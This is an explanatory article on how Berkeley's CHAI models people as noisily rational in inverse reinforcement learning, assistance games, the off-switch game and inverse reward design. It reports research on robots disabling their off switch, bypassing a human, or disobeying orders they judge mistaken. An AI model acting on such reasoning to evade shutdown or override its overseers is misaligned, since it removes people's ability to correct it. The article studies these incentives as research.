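# Why Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI models people as noisily rational

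## Noisy rationality and the 2016 assistance game

Noisy rationality is a model of human choice in which a person usually picks the better option but sometimes a worse one, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It is also called Boltzmann rationality, a name from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability of finding a molecule at a given energy. Between 2016 and 2019, Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the model in designs for machines that infer what a person wants from their behavior.

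Such a machine needs a model of how people choose before it can infer their preferences from their behaviour. A diner who orders the fish may like fish best, or she may have misread the menu. An observer who assumes that diners never err will take the order as proof that she prefers fish, while one who assumes that they order at random can learn nothing about her preferences from it. Between those extremes, the observer's conclusion depends on how often he expects mistakes and what kind he expects.

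Computer scientists call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or state, and searches for behaviour that collects a high total. IRL starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent is pursuing. Andrew Ng and Russell gave early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but people's behaviour seldom is.

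### The choice rule

A noisily rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(A) = exp(c × value of A) / (the sum of exp(c × value) over all options)

The number c is the rationality coefficient. When c is 0, the person chooses at random, and as c grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Some authors instead use the temperature, which is 1/c. For a given c, the probabilities depend only on the differences in value between the options. With c at 1 and two options, the person picks the worse one 48% of the time when the difference is 0.1, 27% of the time when it is 1, and less than 1% of the time when it is 5.

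*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same Berkeley group, traces the rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Luce's central axiom was that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. The exponential rule satisfies this axiom because the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their values.

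Suppose a robot uses the rule to learn a person's preferences, starting with even odds between two hypotheses, "prefers A by 1" and "prefers B by 1". At a coefficient of 1, the person picks A with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Each choice of A multiplies the odds for "prefers A" by e, or about 2.7 (0.73/0.27), and each choice of B divides them by the same number. After the person chooses A, A and B, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "prefers A".

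If the robot instead assumes that people always choose the option they prefer, a sequence containing both A and B has probability zero under either hypothesis, so a single mistaken choice leaves the robot with no way to update. With a coefficient of 3 instead of 1, the same three choices give odds of 20 to 1, so a robot that overrates the person's reliability draws a much firmer conclusion from the same evidence.

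Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) was an early use of the rule in IRL. Their expert takes an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted future reward if the expert acts optimally afterwards. The coefficient that multiplies this value in the exponent represents the observer's confidence in the expert's skill. For each possible reward function, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed actions, then combines the product with the function's prior probability to get the posterior, which is the probability of that reward function given the observed actions.

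They chose this distribution because it was "easy to reason with" and because the observer no longer had to assume an infallible expert. It did not need to describe the expert accurately. They tested the method on two kinds of simulated agent, one that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither agent's errors followed the distribution, but the method still recovered rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

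Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential in a different way. They started from the fact that behaviour never determines a unique reward function; one that gives zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. So they required the predicted paths to match the observed ones, on average, in features such as miles on each type of road. Among the probability distributions that do so, they picked the one with maximum entropy because it adds no preference among paths beyond what the data support, and this choice makes the model noisy. In a world without chance events, that distribution gives each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

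The two versions can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good roads join two towns, and two of them share their first stretch. Ramachandran and Amir's rule works action by action, so it gives the separate road 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path version gives each road a third. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back from training, the path model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, against 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The noisy models described real people somewhat better than the fastest-route model, at least on a task these people did for a living.

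### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) raised two problems with IRL. The first is easy to fix. A robot that learns that a person wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for the person, not start wanting coffee itself. The more fundamental problem is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from it, which rules out teaching. Someone making coffee efficiently would not stop to show the robot where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell later told Filan (2021) in an interview that standard IRL treats the person as unaware of the robot, whereas someone who knows that a new robot is watching will probably act differently.

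Their alternative was the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward function contains parameters that only the human knows, while the robot starts with a prior over them. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, observe each other's action and collect the shared reward. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action, and an optimal solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. The reward function has no separate term for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because both raise the total. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors later treated a person's decision to switch a robot off, and a designer's written reward function, as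 moves in games of this kind.

In the worked example, the human and the robot each move once. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at some weight between 0 and 1, and a staple at one minus that weight. The robot doesn't know the weight and starts by treating every value as equally likely.

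Suppose the weight is 0.49, so staples are very slightly better. A human who acts as if she were alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that the weight is somewhere below one half, acts on the average of that range, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1.00. The robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later.

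If the human makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, the total value is 51 whatever the paperclip weight. If the human makes two staples and the robot then makes 90 more, the total is 92 times the value of a staple. These totals are equal when a staple is worth 51/92, so the human should make one of each whenever the paperclip weight is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when the weight was exactly one half. Acting as if alone is therefore not the best way to teach the robot, even when its algorithm expects that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to deliberately depart from efficient demonstrations.

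### Where the noise enters

Nothing so far involves human error. The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her own reward parameters, and each then followed the plan without error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. Noise enters through the learning algorithm they gave the robot for their experiments, maximum-entropy IRL, whose free parameter λ serves as the rationality coefficient. They adopted the noisy model as part of this algorithm, without presenting evidence that people choose this way or arguing for it as psychology.

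The experiments took place on a grid. In the first half of each run a simulated human steered the robot, and in the second half the robot acted alone from a random square. Rewards depended on either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a spot that the human and the robot both knew. One simulated human maximised reward during the demonstration. The other gave instructive demonstrations by choosing the path with the highest reward minus a penalty. The penalty grew with the gap between the path's features and those the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. In a typical run the reward-maximiser went straight to the highest reward peak and stayed there, while the instructor visited both areas of high reward.

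Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of reward parameters for each condition. Instructive demonstrations did much better on all three measures: the distance between the true and inferred rewards, the difference between the behaviour each would produce, and the regret, which is the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true rewards.

A follow-up experiment kept the instructive human and varied λ, which sets how strongly the robot expects the human to choose the best path. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When λ is zero, the robot expects the human to move randomly whatever the human wants, so it learns nothing from the path. When λ is very high, the robot expects only the single best path. Many reward functions share the same best path, so the human can't show the robot which one is correct.

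In the two-option example, a perfectly rational person chooses A every time whether they prefer it by 1 or by 10, so their choices don't reveal the strength of the preference. Under noisy choice with a coefficient of 1, they choose A 73% of the time if they prefer it by 1 and almost always if they prefer it by 10, so how often they choose A indicates how strong the preference is.

The simulated human in the follow-up picked the best-scoring path every time, yet the robot still did better when its model of her included some noise. This gives a reason for the noisy model that has little to do with human fallibility. Neither experiment involved real people, so the result doesn't show how much noise a robot's model of them should include.

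### Errors with a pattern

Objections came within months, at a summer colloquium series held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group in Berkeley. MIRI (2016) recapped the series in its August newsletter. After a talk by Hadfield-Menell, participants looked for cases in which the assistance game misleads the robot. They accepted that a noisy or slightly biased person would still lead it towards the right reward function, but objected that people with other kinds of irrationality would not.

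Their first case was circular preferences. A person offered pairs of options picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, but picks C most often when offered all three at once. The robot is undecided between two reward functions. One puts B five points above C, the other puts C five points above B, and both put A last. The robot incurs a small penalty for showing all three options, so it shows only B and C. The person picks B, and the robot moves strongly towards the first reward function, even if it could have predicted that answer before asking. It treats the choice as evidence about the person's values, although the choice depended on which options it showed.

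In another case, a person cannot solve a puzzle without a hint, so she gives up. Because the robot must treat her as a capable player, it concludes that she never wanted to solve the puzzle.

Adding noise to the model does not help the robot here. At a coefficient of 1, one choice of B over C multiplies the odds for the first reward function by e⁵, or about 148, and a second identical choice does so again. The exponential rule treats repeated choices as independent draws, so repeating the same mistake counts as overwhelming evidence. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, another early critique, listed procrastination among the irrationalities that are hard to describe as "true preferences + noise". Mindermann and Armstrong turned this worry into a general impossibility result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

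The Berkeley group later revisited the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) called it unrealistic and found a way to drop it that also made the games far quicker to solve. The human in an assistance game knows everything relevant, including her own reward function, so for each plan it considers, the robot's planner can compute how good each human action would be given the robot's response. It can then use any rule that turns those values into choice probabilities, including the exponential rule.

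Because these values include the robot's response, a noisily rational human teaches more reliably when more depends on what the robot learns. In the paperclip example, a human who weighed only her own output would be choosing between 1.02 for two staples, 1.00 for one of each and 0.98 for two paperclips. At a coefficient of 1 she would pick almost at random. If she also counts what the robot will go on to make, the totals are 46.92, 51.00 and 45.08, and she makes one of each about 98% of the time.

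Malik and colleagues tested suboptimal simulated humans on a cooking task in which the robot does not know which recipe the human wants. When the human chose her actions to teach the robot, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, whether she was perfectly or noisily rational. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and 40% if she was noisily rational.

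The robot's own assumption about noise mattered far less, and on this small task it made very little difference as long as the human taught. Among robots trained to expect teaching, one trained for a rational partner and one trained for a noisy partner both averaged about 77% success. Paired with a noisy teacher, they reached 96% and 97%. A follow-up with ten simulated choice rules, half of them biased towards waiting, had similar results.

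A pilot with 12 people gave similar results on teaching. The robot that expected to be taught did clearly better than an IRL robot only on the hardest version of the task, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching. However, Malik and colleagues had told them which robot that was, and most of them had technical backgrounds.

This only partly answers the circular-preferences case. The designers must already know the rule that connects the human's values to her choices. And if that rule always makes the better of two options the likelier choice, as the exponential rule does, it cannot produce a person who usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

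### A test in Minecraft

In the 2025 study, Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, tested the choice of human model in a harder assistance game, set in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The human sees a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each block correctly placed or removed earns one point, and each incorrect one loses one. The researchers wrote an algorithm to play the game, AssistanceZero, which learns to predict both the house and the human's next actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead.

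They compared eight models of the human builder:

- Two came from reward alone. One used reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, the planning method known from chess and Go.
- Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 building sessions, and differed in which sessions they learned from.
- Three used a method called piKL, which starts from one of the imitators and adds a search for actions that earn reward.

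The reward-based models predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. After three minutes, the Boltzmann-like model had finished 79% of a house, while people had finished 25%. The imitation models predicted people's actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them had finished only 9%. The piKL model trained on all the sessions had finished 26% and predicted individual actions nearly as well as the best imitation model.

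Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant on each model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained on the two reward-based models did worst, and the researchers took this to show the trouble with modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. That conclusion is probably too broad. A single trained model represented the whole family of noisy choosers, and it worked so much faster than people that its errors may be due more to that one model than to the exponential rule. The piKL models also kept the assumption that people seek reward, and tied it to recordings of how people build.

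The assistant trained on the best piKL model cut the simulated human's block actions from 245 to 179 per house. It built about 26% of the house itself, compared with about 3% for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. In a study, 16 people each built the same house alone and with three different helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. No participant worked with an assistant trained on the Boltzmann-like model, so the evidence against training assistants with that model comes from simulations and from its poor predictions of people's actions.

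## The off-switch game: deferring to a person who makes mistakes

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016; conference version 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a very small assistance game to study whether this changes when the robot is unsure what the person wants. Human error matters more here than in the paperclip example, because a robot that expects a person to make bad decisions has less reason to let her switch it off.

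### Three moves and a reply

The robot is considering one action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, which we can call U, and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, worth U, or switches it off, worth 0.

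As in any assistance game, these payoffs are the robot's as well as hers.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of a robot assistant that could book a woman into an expensive hotel. As far as the robot knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first and she never errs, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking first is therefore worth 18 on average.

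With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. She lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot always gets whichever is larger, U or 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is strictly best whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

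If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting for her to decide about the hotel is worth half of 10, or 5, so the robot does better to book. More generally, if she approves with probability p whatever the action is worth, waiting is worth p times the action's average value. That is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot gains nothing by deferring to her.

### An error model between the two

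A model of human error for this game therefore has to do two things. It must allow mistakes, and it must keep the human's choice tied to what the action is worth, or the robot has nothing to gain by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the two-option case of the exponential rule, known as the logistic function:

P(the human lets the robot act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β is a temperature, so one number covers the whole range between the faultless human and the coin toss.

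That reason for the rule is a reconstruction. "The Off-Switch Game" gives a more modest one, which is that human decision making is complex and hard to model, so the paper considers "only a very simple kind of suboptimality". The reconstructed reason also supports only part of the rule, because many other error models tie choices to value and nothing in the game so far favours an exponential over them.

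*Human Compatible* mentions human error in the hotel story but doesn't quantify it. The figures below are this reference's own calculation, which adds the logistic rule to the story. The share of mistakes is averaged over all the values the robot thinks the hotel might have.

| Human | Share of choices that are mistakes | Value of waiting | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0% | 18.0 | Wait |
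| Temperature 20 | 24% | 13.7 | Wait |
| Temperature 40 | 35% | 10.3 | Wait |
| Temperature 50 | 38% | 9.4 | Book |
| Coin toss | 50% | 5.0 | Book |

The robot stops deferring at a temperature of about 43. At that point, the woman would turn down the best hotel in the range 20% of the time and accept the worst one 28% of the time.

### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

The robot tolerates so many mistakes partly because a noisily rational person makes most of them when little is at stake. If she made mistakes equally often whatever the hotel was worth, the robot would stop deferring to her once 31% of her choices were mistakes, instead of 36%.

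That gap is small because this robot is very unsure about the hotel, and it is much larger for a confident robot. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shifted the range to −10 to +90, so the robot is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40, and waiting for a faultless human is worth 40.5. Neth supposed the person's answer has a small fixed chance of being the opposite of what she prefers, perhaps because the robot mishears her or she is deceiving herself. If that chance is above about 1.2%, the robot books without asking.

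Under the logistic rule, the same robot would keep deferring until about 8% of her choices were mistakes (also calculated for this report), because nearly all of those mistakes would concern hotels she barely cared about either way. So most of a confident robot's tolerance for error comes from the assumption that serious mistakes are rare. That assumption doesn't fit errors caused by a bad microphone, which doesn't improve when the stakes rise, or by self-deception, which may well get worse.

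The off-switch game was meant to help with the difficulty of writing a correct reward function, because the human could still stop the robot if the designer got it wrong. But once the human's answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, or starting beliefs, and Neth argued that a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write. Neth accepted that a robot with a reasonable prior ought to overrule an unreliable answer when it has good grounds for confidence, but a robot with a strange prior would follow the same reasoning.

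Neth also questioned two assumptions about the robot. One is that it maximises expected value. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can lead an agent to refuse free information because the information might mislead it. The other is that the robot is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, even though exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, had already objected that the logistic rule is typically unrealistic. They replaced it with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. This is useful for describing people who err more in one direction, such as someone who approves bad plans more often than she refuses good ones.

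They overstated their result by presenting the five numbers as sufficient for any pattern of irrationality. Their formula multiplies average values by average error rates, so it is exact only if the chance of a mistake is unrelated to the stakes, both within the good actions and within the bad ones. For the hotel at temperature 20, the formula gives 11.9 as the value of waiting, but the correct value is 13.7.

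### The general formula

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem gives the robot's incentive to wait, meaning the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope of the human's policy) − |μ| × P(the human overrides the robot's best guess)

The human's policy is the curve that gives her probability of approving the action at each value of U. Its slope is how fast that probability rises as U increases, and a steep slope means her decision reveals a lot about U. The theorem averages the slope over the robot's belief, then multiplies this average by σ², which reflects how much the robot has to learn.

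The second term is a loss. The robot's best guess is to act if μ is positive and switch off if μ is negative, and the human overrides it by choosing the opposite. If overrides were random, each would lose |μ| on average.

The proof uses the standard identity for bell curves that the average of U times any smooth function of U equals μ times the function's average, plus σ² times its average slope. Applying this to the human's approval probability gives the value of waiting. Subtracting the value of the better alternative leaves the two terms.

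Suppose the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, which is close to the hotel case. With a faultless human, the first term is 11.3 and the second is 3.7, so waiting gains 7.6. If the human decides by coin toss, the slope is zero, so the first term is zero. She overrides the robot half the time, which makes the second term 5, so waiting loses 5.

For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals the average of P(approve) × P(refuse), divided by the temperature β. The robot therefore has less incentive to wait when β is high, or when it can predict the human's answer almost every time and so learns little from it.

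The theorem assumes a bell curve, so it doesn't apply to the hotel's flat distribution, and the table above comes from direct calculation. It doesn't assume the logistic rule, so it also covers people whose errors follow other patterns. For some of these people, the average slope is negative. The first term is then negative too, and the robot should not wait, however uncertain it is. One example would be a nervous passenger who hits the off switch whenever the car brakes hard, if hard braking prevents accidents.

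### The child in the car

As an example of a person a robot should not defer to, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about its objective, which is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler is unlikely to understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. They thought it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Russell gives a similar example of a naughty two-year-old on the freeway, and writes that the car's refusal to defer "is as it should be".

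In the formula, σ is small, μ is positive and β is high, so the car would lose more from random overrides than it would gain from the information in them. The logistic rule describes the child poorly, though. At high β it predicts a coin toss, whereas a toddler may press any red button within reach. The slope is then zero and an override is certain, so the car would lose all of μ by offering the switch, twice what it would lose with a coin toss. The car should ignore the child under either model, so using the wrong one does no harm here.

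The car example works because the car is right about its passenger. A car that mistook a competent adult for someone with a toddler's judgement would disable the off switch by the same reasoning, and that could do harm. In the hotel case, if the robot estimates the woman's temperature at 40, it asks her, but if it estimates 50, it doesn't. It has to choose before she has said anything, and if it never asks, it gets no answer it can use to correct its estimate.

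### Repeated orders and wrong models

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied a single decision, and they left for later work the case in which the robot's model of the human is wrong. They pointed out that in their game, the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

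In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) replaced the single decision with a series of orders. The robot infers the human's preferences from her orders so far, then decides whether to obey each new one. If she is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If she is noisily rational, the best robot serves her preferences better than an obedient one would, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right for those preferences. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot's disobedience eventually helps her, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences.

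They then tested the robot with errors in its model, including a wrong temperature. A robot that acts on the single best-fitting estimate of her preferences takes the same actions whatever temperature it assumes, because a wrong temperature scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and does not change the ranking of actions. A robot that combines the orders with a prior does behave differently, because the temperature determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

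This result is reassuring about the amount of noise, but only for one kind of robot that has already received its orders. It doesn't cover other kinds of error, and Milli and colleagues warned that "humans are not truly noisily rational".

The other test varied which features the robot's model of the human's preferences included. In simulations where the model left out features that mattered to her, the robot mistook sensible orders for errors. It disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did no lasting damage.

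Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. This recovered some of the loss when features were missing and caused no long-run loss when none were. They concluded that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

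### How uncertain the robot should be

Since σ² multiplies the benefit of waiting, making the robot less certain strengthens its incentive to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy estimate of what the customer wants, and the designer can make the robot treat that estimate as noisier than it is. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and less as its uncertainty grows beyond that. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a robot that discounts good evidence is bad at picking which action to propose.

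Too little uncertainty is also a problem. A robot that is certain of U should wait only for a perfectly rational human, since anyone else's mistakes could only make the outcome worse. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a game where the human first tells the robot some of her preferences and the robot learns from them. They also found that uncertainty is necessary for deference to a person who makes mistakes. It isn't sufficient, as the hotel at temperature 50 shows.

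The main error model adds bell-curve noise to the value of each option. In another version, the human cannot tell apart options that are close in value. The conclusion held under both, so it doesn't depend on the exponential form. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy statements of preference, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly.

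Asking may also take up the human's time. *Human Compatible* treats this as a simple extension: the more time a question takes, the more uncertain the robot must be before it asks. In Benavoli and colleagues' version where sending messages reduces the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses in each of many situations whether to act or ask. The off-switch game is a special case with a single decision. The system's incentive to defer by asking comes from rewards it learns, so the designer doesn't have to build in uncertainty about what the human wants.

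### A rational person who knows less

In all these versions, the human knows what the action is worth, even if she sometimes chooses badly. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, made her perfectly rational but limited what she knows.

In one example, an assistant has code to delete files on a woman's computer. Only she knows whether it runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy, written for 1.0, or modern, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the machine.

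If the assistant always asks, the woman can't tell which kind of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Her policy stays the same, but she now refuses only the code that would crash her machine, and the average rises to 7/4. So half the time, the best assistant runs the code without asking her, even though she makes no reasoning errors.

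Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. If she doesn't, giving her more information can make the best assistant defer less often. A noise term would misdescribe the woman in the example. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0 every time, giving up 3, because that is the correct choice given what she can see.

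## Inverse reward design: reading a written reward function as an imperfect choice

In the off-switch game, the robot learns what a person wants from a single yes or no. Designers usually give a robot far more information in advance by writing it a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should treat this function, the proxy reward, as evidence about what the designer wants, just as it would a demonstration or an order.

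"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises driving on grass. Rob later encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her function gives it is accidental, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into it.

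Rob also knows which environment Alice had in mind when she wrote the function. Hadfield-Menell asked Filan to imagine a company that builds a warehouse of mock living rooms and has engineers adjust a household robot's reward until the robot behaves well there. The finished reward function is good evidence of what the engineers want, but only for situations the warehouse contained.

### Two uses of the exponential rule

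The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training scores well on her true reward:

P(proxy | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × average true reward of the training behaviour)

Here β is a rationality coefficient, so a high value means a careful designer. In this model, an error is a proxy that makes Rob behave worse in training than another proxy would have. If two proxies produce the same training behaviour, Alice is equally likely to write either, even if their numbers differ.

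To choose a proxy, Alice has to predict what Rob will do with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that she expects Rob to follow the path version of the exponential rule, from maximum-entropy IRL, with the proxy as the reward. The model therefore uses the rule twice, to describe Alice's mistakes (measured by the true reward) and the imperfect robot she imagines (measured by the proxy). Only Alice's version has an adjustable coefficient, which they justified by saying that designers are fallible and should not be expected to solve the design problem perfectly.

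"Inverse Reward Design" compares the set-up to ordinary conversation. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The speaker chooses her words by imagining a listener who takes them literally, and the real listener infers what she meant from her choice. Alice likewise chooses a proxy reward by imagining a robot that takes it literally, and Rob infers what she probably wanted.

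### Working backwards

For each candidate true reward w, Rob's posterior is

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × value of the training behaviour under w) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Without it, Rob would favour candidates that give high reward to every behaviour.

Suppose Alice is choosing between two proxies, one that sends Rob across the grass as a short cut and one that keeps it on the dirt. She writes the first. If she mostly cares about speed, the short-cut proxy is better by 2, and at a coefficient of 1 she would write it 88% of the time. If she mostly cares about the lawn, it is worse by 2, and she would write it 12% of the time. Starting from even odds, Rob now favours speed over lawn by e², or about 7.4 to 1. At a coefficient of 3, the odds would be about 400 to 1.

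We can split "speed" into three candidates that agree about dirt and grass but assign a square of lava −10, 0 and +10. Training contained no lava, so no proxy could have sent Rob into it. All three candidates therefore give the training behaviour the same value and have the same Z, so their relative odds remain the same as in the prior.

This would still be true if Alice never made a mistake. Rob is unsure about lava because training included none, and no value of Alice's coefficient changes that. The coefficient determines how confident Rob is about what training did test, such as how much grass is worth crossing for a shorter path. The noise therefore doesn't describe Alice forgetting about lava, the oversight that motivates the paper, because her proxy may have been perfect for the environment she considered.

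It also follows that Rob's beliefs about lava are just its prior. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), asked what to do about the prior. The published paper says only that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

### Two approximations

With two proxies, Z is easy to compute. But real reward functions have adjustable weights, so Alice could have written infinitely many, and working out Rob's behavior under each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways to get around this difficulty.

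One approximation is to draw a limited sample of proxies, plan for each, and add up the results. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that including the candidate reward in the sum helped.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths through the training environment, raised to the power β, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. Rob works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then infers the reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more Rob trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it assumes.

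That reading of β is only approximate, because one careful choice is not quite the same evidence as several careless ones that agree. Suppose training allows only two behaviours, each proxy reliably produces one of them, and β is 3. Rob wants to know whether Alice prefers the chosen behaviour by 1 or by 10. Under the original model, she would choose it 95% of the time if she preferred it by 1 and practically always if she preferred it by 10, so Rob learns almost nothing about the strength of her preference. Three demonstrations at a coefficient of 1 would all show the chosen behaviour only 39% of the time if the preference were weak, so they would lead Rob to favour the strong one by about 2.6 to 1. In this small case, the approximation makes a trusted designer's preferences look stronger than her choice warrants.

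### Planning for the worst case

Being unsure about lava is not enough to keep Rob out of it. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and the detour reduces the reward by 1. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, for all the robot knows, the strange new terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

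Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot cautious. It draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample. The direct route is worth −10 at worst and the detour −1, so Rob takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at this failed completely, and it took him a long time to find out why. The exponential rule depends only on differences in value, so the evidence can't show whether a constant should be added to all of a candidate's rewards. Adding 100 to all the rewards under the candidate that puts lava at −10 doesn't change the choices it predicts. But that candidate now gives the direct route a value of 90 and the detour 99, so it is no longer the worst case for either. The direct route's worst value becomes 0 while the detour's is still −1, so Rob takes the direct route and drives into the lava.

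The solution is to choose a reference point whose value is the same under every candidate reward function. If the reference point is Rob's starting position, Rob tends to stay put when it is very unsure, whereas if it is the average of what Rob would have encountered in training, Rob looks for something similar to do. The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the test maps being much like the training map. The designer has to decide what the robot should fall back on, because the robot cannot infer that from the proxy.

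They also found it much more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path. A sampled reward function then needs to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain, rather than to all of them.

Worst-case planning makes the designer's coefficient matter even less for lava, because once a pessimistic candidate is in the sample, the planner gives it full weight no matter how improbable it is.

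### Lavaland

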